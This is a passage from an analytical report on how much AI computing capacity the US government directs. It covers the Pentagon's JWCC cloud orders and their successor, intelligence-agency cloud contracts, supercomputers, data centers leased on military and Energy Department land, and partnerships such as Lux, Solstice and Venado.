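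The department placed its first orders in March 2023, worth up to $3.8 million for each vendor, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*. By August 2023 it had placed 13 orders worth over $200 million (Defense News, 2023). A year later, DefenseScoop reported a total of just under $1 billion. In 2025 George Lamb, a Pentagon official responsible for cloud modernization, said the total was $2.7 billion (MeriTalk, 2025). A DISA official later said it was more than $3.9 billion as of the last fiscal year, apparently the one that ended in September 2025 (Perez, MeriTalk).

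These totals probably count what orders could be worth over their whole lives, as the DISA director said of the 2023 figure, so they may make growth look faster than it is. Obligations were far lower, at about $1 billion in September 2026, according to figures from the data company GovTribe in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026).

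| Vendor | JWCC obligations, September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $564 million | 55% |
| Microsoft | $291 million | 28% |
| Google and Oracle together | About $175 million | 17% |

Amazon's lead is clear, but its size is uncertain. HigherGov's *HC105023D0005* showed $791.9 million in obligations for Amazon's contract in August 2026, well above GovTribe's later figure. The same page also lists $1.5 billion as obligated, probably a labeling error, because that is the sum of the $791.9 million and the $703.3 million listed as "funded backlog." The page also puts the share of the ceiling used at 9 percent, which fits the lower number. If HigherGov is right about Amazon and GovTribe is right about the other three, total obligations are about $1.25 billion. Either way, the department had committed less than 15 percent of the ceiling after most of the contract's term had passed.

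The contract has separate order lines for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret services, so the department can at least break down its orders by sensitivity. Lamb said in 2025 that about 50 percent of the $2.7 billion was for unclassified work, 30 percent for classified work and 10 percent for Top Secret, which adds up to only 90 percent. If those figures are right, about $1.1 billion in potential orders was for classified regions, and actual obligations there were presumably much smaller.

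JWCC also covers only part of the department's cloud buying. The two Navy agreements above sat outside it. The Navy has since moved toward JWCC, awarding competitive orders to Google and Oracle in December 2025 (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders for Google Cloud*). By June 2026 it had one JWCC order with each of the four vendors to cover all its cloud use (ExecutiveBiz, *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*). Some of JWCC's growth may therefore be existing spending moved from other contracts, which adds no new machines.

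### What the orders reserve

JWCC as signed in 2022 reserved almost no computing capacity. Vendors could not list "reserved instances" in their JWCC catalogs, and the government refused any commitment that might run past the end of a task order. The Department of Defense said it might consider reserved instances in individual orders once it had controls to keep them within fiscal and contract law. The legal worry is that an official who promises three years of payments may be promising money that Congress has not yet provided, because Congress provides money for limited periods. The order notices discussed here give no sign that the department has changed its position.

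In Amazon's commercial cloud, a "reserved instance" is mainly a discount for customers who commit to one or three years of use. Some versions also hold capacity for the customer in a particular zone, but others only lower the price. An auditor who found reserved instances on a military bill would still have to check whether they held capacity. The Navy expects larger volume discounts from its four combined orders, but those also affect only the price.

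Short reservations fit the rules better, because an agency could book accelerators in GovCloud for the six-month maximum and finish well within a one-year order.

JWCC provides access to dedicated capacity. Amazon needs approval from the proper security authority to let anyone outside the Defense Department use classified JWCC infrastructure. It also needs approval to reuse the equipment at a different classification level or to hand classified components to a body outside the department. These restrictions apply even when the machines are idle. An agency with a $50,000 order for Secret services draws on the same restricted pool as one with a $50 million order, and neither has a guaranteed share.

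A Secret or Top Secret order under JWCC is metered use of dedicated capacity. The size of these orders is a poor guide to how much capacity exists, because a vendor may have built far more than agencies have used. Amazon could also have built its capacity to serve the CIA or in the hope of future business. A contract's ceiling usually overstates how many machines the government can use, while its metered bills may understate the number.

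Amazon owns the pool, and the contract requires it to keep legal title to the infrastructure, or some other claim of right over it, so that it can make urgent security changes. Under the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, vendors supply the equipment and staff, and work at their own facilities unless a contracting officer agrees otherwise.

Some orders may also reserve hardware. In June 2026 the Navy listed access to "private infrastructures and dedicated connections" among the benefits of its four JWCC orders, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders for Joint Warfighting* (2026). A dedicated connection is a network line, but "private infrastructures" could mean servers that only the Navy uses. It could equally mean an ordinary government region closed to the public, so the phrase isn't enough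 evidence of reserved hardware.

### How much of this is AI?

The department has not published the share of JWCC orders that pays for AI, and the share cannot be worked out from the contract's structure. The order lines are divided by classification level and by whether they cover cloud services or support such as training and help desks, but they do not distinguish an accelerator from a database or an email archive. JWCC covers the department's "business and mission operations", which include payroll as well as targeting.

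Cloud companies price accelerator servers separately from ordinary ones, so monthly invoices should show how many accelerator hours each agency used. DISA could add these up across the four vendors and publish a total without naming any user, though it might object that even a total would give an adversary useful information. Until it does, outsiders can set only loose limits on the number of accelerators in use. If the department had spent the whole $1.25 billion on accelerators at $4 an hour since March 2023, it would have had about 10,000 running at any time. The true number is probably a small fraction of that, because older office and data systems almost certainly account for most of the bill.

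That estimate covers only JWCC, and an agency can also use AI without renting an accelerator. If it pays an AI company per query or buys software with a built-in model, the computing cost is included in the price. Defense contracts for AI models therefore pay for some computing that does not appear in cloud orders.

### JWCC's successor

DISA had planned to open the competition for a follow-on, then called JWCC Next, in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in March. It renamed the program the Unified Cloud Marketplace (UCM) and released the main solicitation in September, about half a year late. The new contract, UCM Core, has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over a five-year base period and a five-year option. Bids were due on October 6, and DISA appears not to have made an award by early December.

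UCM Core has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over ten years, compared with $9 billion over five years for JWCC. The annual ceiling therefore rises 20 percent, from $1.8 billion to $2.16 billion, which is not evidence that military computing is about to double. Some of the money could also come from civilian agencies, because UCM Core is open to customers across the federal government, according to Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*.

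The solicitation lists AI among its objectives, along with security, reliability and service at remote bases with poor connections. Edwards describes seven tasks for the winners, none specific to AI. Like JWCC, the contract will cover every level from unclassified to Top Secret.

A companion contract, UCM Premier, might matter more for AI because it will admit smaller cloud companies, while Core is limited to the largest American ones. Premier will include providers of what DISA calls "non-hyperscale infrastructure-as-a-service", which would seem to fit companies such as CoreWeave. Those companies would still need security authorization, but MeriTalk reported that new vendors could begin joining while they pursue it and that agencies could assess their products in the meantime. DISA expects to release the Premier solicitation in early 2027, and Washington Technology reported that awards would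 follow in the third quarter. That schedule may slip, as Core's did, and JWCC's ordering period ends in December 2027.

### The intelligence contracts

Much less is public about the intelligence agencies' cloud contracts. The CIA awarded its C2E contract to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle in November 2020. In 2019 it had told potential bidders that the program could be worth tens of billions of dollars over its life. The CIA doesn't publish a running total of orders, so outsiders can't compare ceiling and obligations even roughly, as they can for JWCC.

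The five C2E vendors compete for orders at different classification levels, and they do not all have to serve every level, according to Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract*. Forrester thought this might explain why IBM won a place on C2E but was not invited to bid for JWCC, which requires vendors to cover all levels. A count of C2E vendors therefore overstates how many have Top Secret machines. A company can also start with less sensitive work and build a Top Secret region later if the orders justify the cost.

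The NSA, by contrast, chose a single vendor. Its contract, code-named WildandStormy, is the $10 billion award to Amazon described earlier. GAO upheld part of Microsoft's protest in October 2021 because it found aspects of the NSA's evaluation unreasonable. The protest delayed the work by months, but after reassessing the proposals, the NSA chose Amazon again in April 2022.

Nobody outside government knows how much of WildandStormy's $10 billion the NSA has used. The NSA wanted to move its main store of intelligence data to a commercial cloud, and storage mostly needs disks, with few accelerators. Searching that data with AI models would need many more accelerators, and is easier when they are in the same cloud as the data. The contract may therefore lead to much larger AI purchases than the NSA had in mind in 2021, but its dollar value doesn't show whether that has happened.

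### Audits, lock-in and data about use

In December 2015 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the department had no complete list of its cloud contracts, and so could not tell whether moving to the cloud was saving money. JWCC should have made tracking easier, because it brings many purchases under one contract with common reporting. For instance, vendors must send DISA quarterly reports on orders placed by other contracting offices. This reporting does not cover purchases outside JWCC.

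In 2023, GAO examined a narrower cost, the fees that cloud companies charge customers to move data out. These fees can cause vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving costs too much. GAO found that the department had negotiated discounts on the fees but had no way to track the fees across all its offices. It recommended a plan and timetable for adopting a tracking tool, and the department agreed.

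Defense officials told GAO that these transfer fees were not the main cause of lock-in. They pointed to staff who know only one company's systems and to software that depends on services only one company offers. This is plausible, because a team that has spent five years building on Amazon's databases would have to rewrite much of its software to move to Google, even if the transfer were free. AI could worsen the problem, because software tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips may need substantial changes to run well on Nvidia's.

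JWCC has some protections against lock-in. A vendor may not obstruct the government's efforts to extract its data, and the government has up to 30 days after an order or the contract expires to finish extracting it. Prices may not exceed the vendor's commercial prices. But the work statement excludes migration services, so an agency that wants help switching vendors has to buy it under another contract. UCM Core will make the portability of data and applications one of its seven tasks, which suggests that DISA still considers lock-in an unsolved problem.

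All four companies may compete for JWCC orders, but the number of bids varies. The $28.6 million order of May 2025 drew four bids, while one of the largest known orders drew only one. In that order, the Missile Defense Agency bought two and a half years of cloud services from Amazon for $397.6 million, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The single bid may reflect lock-in. The words "Segment 2" suggest that the agency was extending a system it already had, and rivals have little reason to prepare an expensive bid for work that would be hard to move. But the other companies may instead have had no suitable service or found the job unattractive.

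## Government AI clusters run by contractors and data centers on federal land

Some military computing sits outside the cloud contracts. An agency can buy its own machines and hire a company to run them, or pay to use contractor-owned machines. It can also lease public land to a developer that builds a private data center there. The leased sites are by far the largest, but the government may get little or none of their computing capacity.

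| Question | Government-owned, contractor-operated | Contractor-owned, contractor-operated | Private data center on leased federal land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys the chips? | The agency | The contractor, which recovers the cost through its fees | The developer or its tenants |
| Who schedules jobs? | The contractor's staff, following the agency's priorities | The contractor, following whatever priorities the contract sets | The developer or its tenants, except on any part set aside for the government |
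| Who may use spare time? | Other users the agency approves | Whoever the contract allows | Commercial customers |
| Who keeps the hardware at the end? | The agency | Usually the contractor | The developer or its tenants |

These are the usual terms, and a particular contract can change any of them.

### The Defense Department's own supercomputers

The High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) provides supercomputers for the Defense Department's researchers, weapons testers and engineers. It has five centers, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Laboratory, the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center and the Navy host one each, and the fifth is on Maui. The Engineer Research and Development Center, in Vicksburg, Mississippi, manages the program.

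The British defense company BAE Systems helps run the centers under a five-year, $699 million contract (about $140 million a year) that ends in June 2027. DefenseScoop describes the work as operations, maintenance and management, so the contract gives little indication of how many computers the program has.

The government buys the machines separately. In June 2025 it awarded Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) $28 million for work at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, according to EnvZone's *$28M Army Contract to Boost DoD Supercomputing Awarded to Hewlett Packard Enterprise* (2025). The Army obligated the full amount from its procurement funds on the day of the award. A hardware purchase is much better evidence of capacity than a cloud order, because the agency has the machine whether or not anyone uses it. Other purchases are less clear, such as the order that FedData, a Maryland company,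 won in December 2024, which could reach $169 million only if the government exercises all its options (Collins, 2024).

On a shared supercomputer, users normally submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software starts each one when enough processors are free. The agency decides how many hours each project gets and whose jobs go first, while the contractor's staff keep the queue running. Low-priority jobs from other approved users can run on idle processors. BAE has no claim on that spare time, and when its contract ends, the machines will stay in place for the next operator. The program can also move them at its discretion, and has planned to ship one from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio to Vicksburg.

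A purchase from the fiscal 2022 budget brought the program's total to about 120 petaflops, or 120 quadrillion calculations per second, according to HPCMP. Supercomputer ratings usually refer to calculations on 64-bit numbers, which physical simulations need for accuracy, but AI models work well with 16 bits or fewer. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly one petaflop at 16 bits and about 0.067 at 64. The program's total would therefore equal about 1,800 H100s if both were measured at 64 bits. Ignoring the difference in precision would give a figure of about 120.

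Neither number measures the program's AI capacity well, because that capacity depends on how many of its machines contain accelerators. The total is also several years old, and the program has bought more hardware since. All of the program's capacity is state-directed compute, but much of it is probably used for simulations, such as modeling airflow over a wing, so only part of it belongs in an estimate of military AI.

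### Machines that contractors own

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs six research centers for the federal government, has a cluster called the Federal AI Sandbox. Agencies use it to test, prototype and deploy AI applications. The cluster cost $20 million, has 248 H100s and is in Ashburn, Virginia, according to MITRE (2024). MITRE was still offering it to agencies in March 2026 (MITRE, 2026).

Anthony Robbins, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters that MITRE acquired the computer itself and that the government generally lacked the infrastructure to develop AI applications, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NVIDIA and MITRE team up on an AI sandbox* (2024). Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying the government lacked infrastructure, but Robbins seems to have had a point. The cluster was meant to serve the whole federal government, yet it had about half as many chips as a single customer can now reserve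 in Amazon's GovCloud.

The price works out to about $81,000 per chip, well above the cost of an H100 alone, so it presumably includes servers, networking and storage. An agency that already works with one of MITRE's centers may find the sandbox convenient because it can test an idea without buying hardware or holding a competition among cloud vendors. But MITRE owns the machine, so an agency's access depends on its agreement with MITRE.

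When a contractor owns a cluster, the government can pay for the whole machine and still not own it when the contract ends. Suppose a company buys a $20 million cluster and charges an agency $6 million a year to use it. After five years the agency has paid $30 million, and the company still owns the hardware. This may be a reasonable deal, since the fee also covers staff and electricity and the chips are old by then. If the cluster has held classified data, the company will have trouble reselling it because it must at least destroy the drives, and a sensible bidder would include that loss in its price.

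The NSA's $2 billion deal with HPE for high-performance computing may be another example of privately owned capacity dedicated to the government, with 100 times the value of MITRE's sandbox. An HPE executive linked the deal to the need to run AI and analytics on massive sets of data, Defense Daily reported. The deal fits this category if HPE owns the machines and runs them only for the NSA. If the NSA owns them, they belong with the government's own supercomputers.

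Specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave could supply clusters of this kind, but their government businesses are at an earlier stage. CoreWeave announced in October 2025 that it intended to enter the federal market and would seek FedRAMP and other authorizations (CoreWeave, 2025). Its 2026 agreement with Leidos does not specify how many chips will be deployed. According to CoreWeave, the government's missions and "federal appropriation priorities" will determine what the companies deploy, which suggests that they are waiting for agencies to secure funding.

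CoreWeave's interest is partly financial. It had $99.4 billion of contracted future business in early 2026, much of it from a few customers, including $21 billion from Meta, according to The Next Web (2026). Government work would reduce its dependence on them. CoreWeave could also easily afford to build a modest government cluster, since MITRE's sandbox cost less than 1 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

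### The government as landlord

In January 2025, President Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for advanced AI data centers supported by renewable energy. President Donald Trump revoked that order in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. He still told the two departments and the Interior Department to identify sites, streamline environmental reviews and lease land competitively for projects of 100 megawatts or more, CoStar reported.

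The military services already had the legal power to lease land for data centers. Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code lets them lease out land that they are not fully using but do not want to give up, in deals they call enhanced use leases. The Army's first data center solicitation required rent in cash, in kind or both, worth at least the fair market rent as determined by the Army. Terms can run to 50 years, and the government may keep ownership of the land and a right to inspect, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). The right to inspect does not let the government decide which computing jobs run in the data center.

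The agencies have asked for quite different things in return for their land.

| Land | Developer | Planned size | What the government would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle, in negotiation | About 100 megawatts at first, 3 gigawatts by 2029 | A dedicated portion of the computing, instead of cash |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne, in negotiation | 1,201 acres | A dedicated portion of the computing, instead of cash |
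| Nine more Army bases | Bids due January 18, 2027 | Depends on the bids | Backup power for the base, and possibly space for Top Secret work |
| Five Air Force bases | Competition began in October 2025 | At least 100 megawatts per project | Rent, first refusal on power in an outage, and a chance to buy computing |
| Savannah River Site, South Carolina (NNSA) | Amentum, in negotiation | 1 gigawatt | Depends on the lease under negotiation |

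### Computing as rent at Fort Bliss and Dugway

In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations to build data centers on its land. Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, beside El Paso. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would build at Dugway. The Army hopes the Fort Bliss data center will begin operating in fiscal 2027 and the Dugway one in fiscal 2029, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026).

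Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has called this the first data center of its size "that the Pentagon has ever done." But Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* quotes an Army spokesperson confirming that both sites "are indeed commercial data centers." The developers will pay for them, run them and sell the computing that the Army does not receive. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Carlyle plans to use most of the capacity at Fort Bliss for its own business, while the military gets a more secure portion. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army wants its share for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems.

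If the secure portion consists of separate hardware that only the Army uses, it will be dedicated capacity. The rest will be ordinary commercial computing on an Army base. If the Army gets 5 percent of the first 100 megawatts, and each megawatt supports 500 accelerators, it would have about 2,500 accelerators, ten times as many as MITRE's sandbox. Counting the full 3 gigawatts as military would give a total of 1.5 million.

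The 5 percent is invented, because the parties have not announced the Army's share. The rule on rent sets only a low minimum. If the fair rent for the land at Fort Bliss were $10,000 per acre per year, also an invented figure, the Army would be owed about $13.8 million a year. At $4 per accelerator per hour, that would pay for about 395 accelerators running around the clock, less than 1 percent of what a 100-megawatt site could hold. The Army can bargain for more, and its spokesperson has called its share "a key portion," but the law would let it accept very little computing.

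Tyson Slocum, who directs the energy program at the advocacy group Public Citizen, worries that developers will get the land too cheaply. The Army replies that it will gain computing without spending cash or taking on financial risk. Both could be right, since a developer might pay far less than what the site is worth to the company, and the Army might still get more computing than it could have bought with rent from the unused desert.

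A share of the computing could also lose most of its value, because the 50-year leases would outlast perhaps ten generations of AI chips. If the Army accepted a fixed set of machines, they would be of little use by the 2030s. A fixed percentage of the site's power, or a promise to replace the chips regularly, would hold its value much better.

It is also unclear who would buy the chips. *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power"), a Chinese news article by 李, reports that the *Financial Times* put the investment at about $2 billion for each project. At the $38 million per megawatt implied by Amazon's government expansion, $2 billion would pay for only about 53 megawatts, including chips, and 3 gigawatts would cost $114 billion. The $2 billion therefore probably covers a first phase, and perhaps only its buildings and power supply. Data center developers often rent such space to tenants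 that install their own servers. If these projects work that way, Carlyle or CyrusOne would have to buy accelerators specially for the Army or get them from a tenant.

Neither project was certain to go ahead. At Fort Bliss, the parties had not yet signed a term sheet in May 2026, and an environmental review was to follow. Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, urged the Army to slow down and consider a site farther from homes. Escobar also pointed out that the Army had not finished assessing how to protect the data center from attack, although it planned to build it right beside the base's perimeter fence.

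Power may be an even bigger obstacle. The target of 3 gigawatts by 2029 is slightly more than the total generating capacity of El Paso's electric utility. The Army says developers will build their own power and water systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers*, and officials consider natural gas turbines the most likely source of electricity for Fort Bliss. To meet the target, developers would have to build those plants in about three years.

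### Power first in the Army's latest round

The Army issued a broader solicitation on November 19, 2026, covering nine bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. This time it mainly wants electricity. Companies may propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will reject proposals for a data center alone. The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, according to Cook (2026) in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*.

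Each power plant must be able to restore electricity to its base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it running for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to operate independently for at least three months, so a plant that met only the 14-day minimum would not be enough. A winning bid could thus give the Army a power plant without any computing capacity.

If a developer includes a data center, the Army's first choice is an isolated campus built to the ICD 705 standards for Top Secret work, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Its second choice is a large facility for AI and scientific computing. An isolated campus would be much closer to a military data center than the Fort Bliss project is, because commercial customers would have little reason to pay for the extra security. It would also be a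 risky investment unless an agency committed to using it.

By the time a lease ends, the developer must have removed the project and restored the land to its earlier condition, unless the Army has negotiated to take over the data center.

### Rent from the Air Force's sites

The Air Force has offered land on terms that do not automatically give it computing capacity. In October 2025 it invited proposals for Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Mesch (2025) reported in *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* that the solicitation was aimed at commercial rather than military uses. Each project had to have a capacity of at least 100 megawatts and cost more than $500 million.

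Developers will own and run the data centers and pay rent in cash, in kind or both. Where a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force wants the first chance to buy its electricity during a grid outage, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The base would have to negotiate separately for any power it takes. The government will also be able to buy computing services but won't be required to, ClearanceJobs reported. It would then be much like any other customer, and none of the computing would count as state-directed until an agency signed a contract for it.

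Some sites may never have a data center. According to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, companies in the competition decided not to submit proposals for Arnold by the May 29, 2026 deadline. The Air Force has also sought partners for three bases in Alaska, including Clear Space Force Station, which covers 11,500 acres. A list of the bases on offer would be a poor forecast of what companies will build, and a worse one of what the military will use.

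### Energy Department land

The U.S. Department of Energy identified 16 possible data center sites in April 2025 and said it had narrowed them to four by July: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky, and Savannah River. The department's laboratories have long run their own supercomputers, but these projects are private developments that would share only the department's land.

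In July 2026, NNSA chose the government contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a data center with its own power source at Savannah River, which produces material for nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). According to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, the plan starts with natural gas and later moves to advanced nuclear reactors, and its stated aims are to lower energy costs and help power the global AI race. Both aims are commercial or national rather than specific to nuclear weapons. If the lease resembles the Air Force's, NNSA, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, will own the land under a gigawatt of computing but will have no right to use that computing without paying.

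## Partnerships between national laboratories and technology companies

In addition to leasing land to companies, the Department of Energy is partnering with them on supercomputers for its national laboratories. The government has normally bought these machines outright, but in October 2025 the department announced an arrangement in which technology companies help pay for a laboratory's supercomputer and get part of its computing power. The first of these machines, Lux, is now running in Tennessee, and Nvidia and Oracle plan to build a much larger one, Solstice, in Illinois. The department didn't say how much time the companies would get when it announced the two machines, so outsiders can't calculate how much of either is state-directed compute.

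### Government laboratories with private managers

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors manage all but one. The government owns the site and most of the equipment, while the contractor employs the scientists and runs the laboratory day to day. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research nonprofit Battelle, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Triad National Security manages Los Alamos in New Mexico for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). As at the Defense Department's supercomputer centers, machines bought with federal money normally stay when the contractor changes.

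Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design US nuclear weapons. They have bought very large computers since the early Cold War, and have depended on them even more since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests. To judge whether an aging warhead would still work, scientists now simulate the explosion. They divide the weapon into a huge number of small cells and calculate the pressure, temperature and movement of material in each one, in tiny time steps. Smaller cells and shorter steps give a more accurate answer but need a bigger computer.

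Livermore's El Capitan, which runs weapon simulations, was the world's second-fastest supercomputer in June 2026 and draws almost 30 megawatts, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Its listed core count implies about 45,000 AMD accelerators. Rob Neely, who heads weapon simulation at Livermore, called it a powerhouse for both AI and simulation, DC Post MEA reported. The weapons laboratories therefore had a large AI computer entirely under government control before any of the new partnerships began.

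### Buying a computer and sharing one

In an ordinary purchase, a laboratory describes the computer it needs, companies compete to supply it, and the government pays for it and decides who may use it. Oak Ridge and Argonne mostly do unclassified science, and outside researchers apply to them for computing hours. The largest application program, INCITE, has traditionally awarded about 60 percent of the hours on the biggest machines, and the manufacturer has no claim on any of that time.

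In the new model, the department and its partners both invest in the computer and use it. A department official said the companies would provide the capital and the machines, which the department would host, according to The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). The department can offer a site with electricity, cooling and experienced staff, which AI companies need.

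The partners could divide a machine in several ways. Each side could have its own racks, which it could use at any time but which would sit idle when it had no work. The two sides could instead share one queue, each with a quota of hours, so that idle chips can go to whoever has a job waiting. The laboratory could also have priority on the whole machine while the company sells whatever capacity is left. A stated share such as "half the machine" would mean something different under each arrangement, and only separate racks would clearly give the laboratory reserved capacity.

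Classified work is hard to do on shared machines, because weapons scientists would need their own air-gapped racks. This may be why the department has presented them mainly as tools for open science.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Original schedule | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X, number not announced | Early 2026 | Running in November 2026 |
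| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number not announced | Delivery in 2028 | On order |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | First half of 2026 | In planning in June 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No date announced | In planning in June 2026 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | Opened in April 2024 | On a classified network since 2025 |

### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

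The Department of Energy announced Lux and Discovery on the same day, and both are HPE-built machines with AMD chips, but only Lux is shared. Discovery is part of the "traditional procurement model," according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). The official's remark about sharing seemed to cover both machines, so readers of the early news reports could easily have thought Discovery was a partnership too.

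Lux runs on Oracle's cloud platform, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). The Department of Energy listed fusion, new materials and the power grid among its intended uses, and did not mention nuclear weapons. Stephen Streiffer, the laboratory's director, expected Lux to have about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers. AMD had not announced how many accelerators Lux would contain, and Jon Peddie Research speculated in *AMD retains first place on the Top500 list* that the number might be classified or undecided. Undecided seems more likely, because Lux is meant for open science.

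Lux entered the TOP500 at number 14 in November 2026, as Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. That ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to AI performance. A few days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux was live.

Discovery will not replace any of this soon, since it is due to arrive in 2028 and begin operating in 2029. Oak Ridge expects it to be far faster than Frontier, its current flagship. The department said the total investment in Discovery and Lux was more than $1 billion. According to AMD, this includes both private and public money, but neither AMD nor the department gave the split. Discovery, as the new flagship, probably accounts for most of the total. The full sum therefore overstates what taxpayers paid, and it overstates the price of Lux even more.

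### Solstice and Equinox at Argonne

Argonne National Laboratory's planned Solstice system would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, more than twice El Capitan's number of accelerators, and its Equinox system would have 10,000, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Oracle also agreed to give Department of Energy researchers immediate access to other Nvidia chips while they wait for the new systems, but Argonne didn't announce how many.

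Argonne published no power figure for Equinox or Solstice. At 500 accelerators per megawatt, Equinox would need about 20 megawatts, which is less than El Capitan uses. Solstice would need about 200 megawatts, nearly seven times as much as El Capitan. Argonne plans to put Equinox in an existing computing building, but Solstice almost certainly needs a new building and a much larger electricity supply.

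Money could be just as hard to find. At the $38 million per megawatt implied by Amazon's government expansion, Solstice would cost about $7.6 billion. This estimate is rough because the machine may need less power than assumed, but it helps explain why the department wanted partners and suggests that they will expect a lot in return.

NVIDIA (2025) described Solstice as a "bold US investment" for public researchers. The partnership also includes "industry investments and use cases," according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*, so companies will presumably use part of the machine for commercial work. The government would have the use of 90,000 of the 100,000 chips if the companies keep 10 percent, but only 10,000, no more than Equinox has, if they keep 90 percent.

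Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, wrote that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice. He thinks Equinox, like Lux, will be an Oracle "dedicated region," in which Oracle installs a copy of its cloud in the customer's building and normally owns the hardware. If Lockwood is right, Oracle may own a supercomputer inside a government laboratory.

Both projects have been slow to start. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that the smaller machine was due in the first half of 2026, and Argonne National Laboratory had said that construction would begin immediately. In June 2026, Argonne still described both machines as "in the planning stages." An estimate of current capacity should exclude all 110,000 chips until Oracle and Nvidia install them.

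### Venado's move to classified work

At Los Alamos, a company supplied the AI model for Venado, a supercomputer the government already had. HPE built Venado in 2024 with 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an Nvidia accelerator. It probably needs only a few megawatts. In its first year, scientists used it for unclassified research on subjects such as new materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid.

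In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help OpenAI deploy them. Mark Chadwick, a senior official quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), said that the laboratory had always planned to move Venado, but that rapid progress in AI made it happen quickly.

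By late August 2025, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on the classified network for all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory said the planned work included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. The Albuquerque Journal reported that OpenAI had said up to 15,000 scientists would have access. That figure is a limit on eligibility, not a count of users, who now also need security clearances.

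Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called Venado a "government computing resource," and OpenAI has not announced any claim to time on it. Within about a year of Venado's opening, its 2,560 accelerators moved from open science to national security work without the government buying any chips. A list of public and private supercomputers would not show this change between 2024 and 2025, because Venado's owner stayed the same. Los Alamos planned to install another AI machine for basic research in 2026, which would offset at least some of the loss to open science.

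### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy, which leads the program, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. National security is also among the program's goals.

Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the energy secretary to set up an American Science and Security Platform that would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, scientific data and AI models. The secretary had 90 days to identify the available computing, including industry partners' machines, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The order provided no money and made the work subject to whatever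 funding Congress provided.

It also came a month after the department announced Lux, Solstice and Equinox. Amir calls Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer, but the mission adopted an existing Oak Ridge partnership. Counting a "Genesis" machine and that partnership separately would therefore count the same chips twice.

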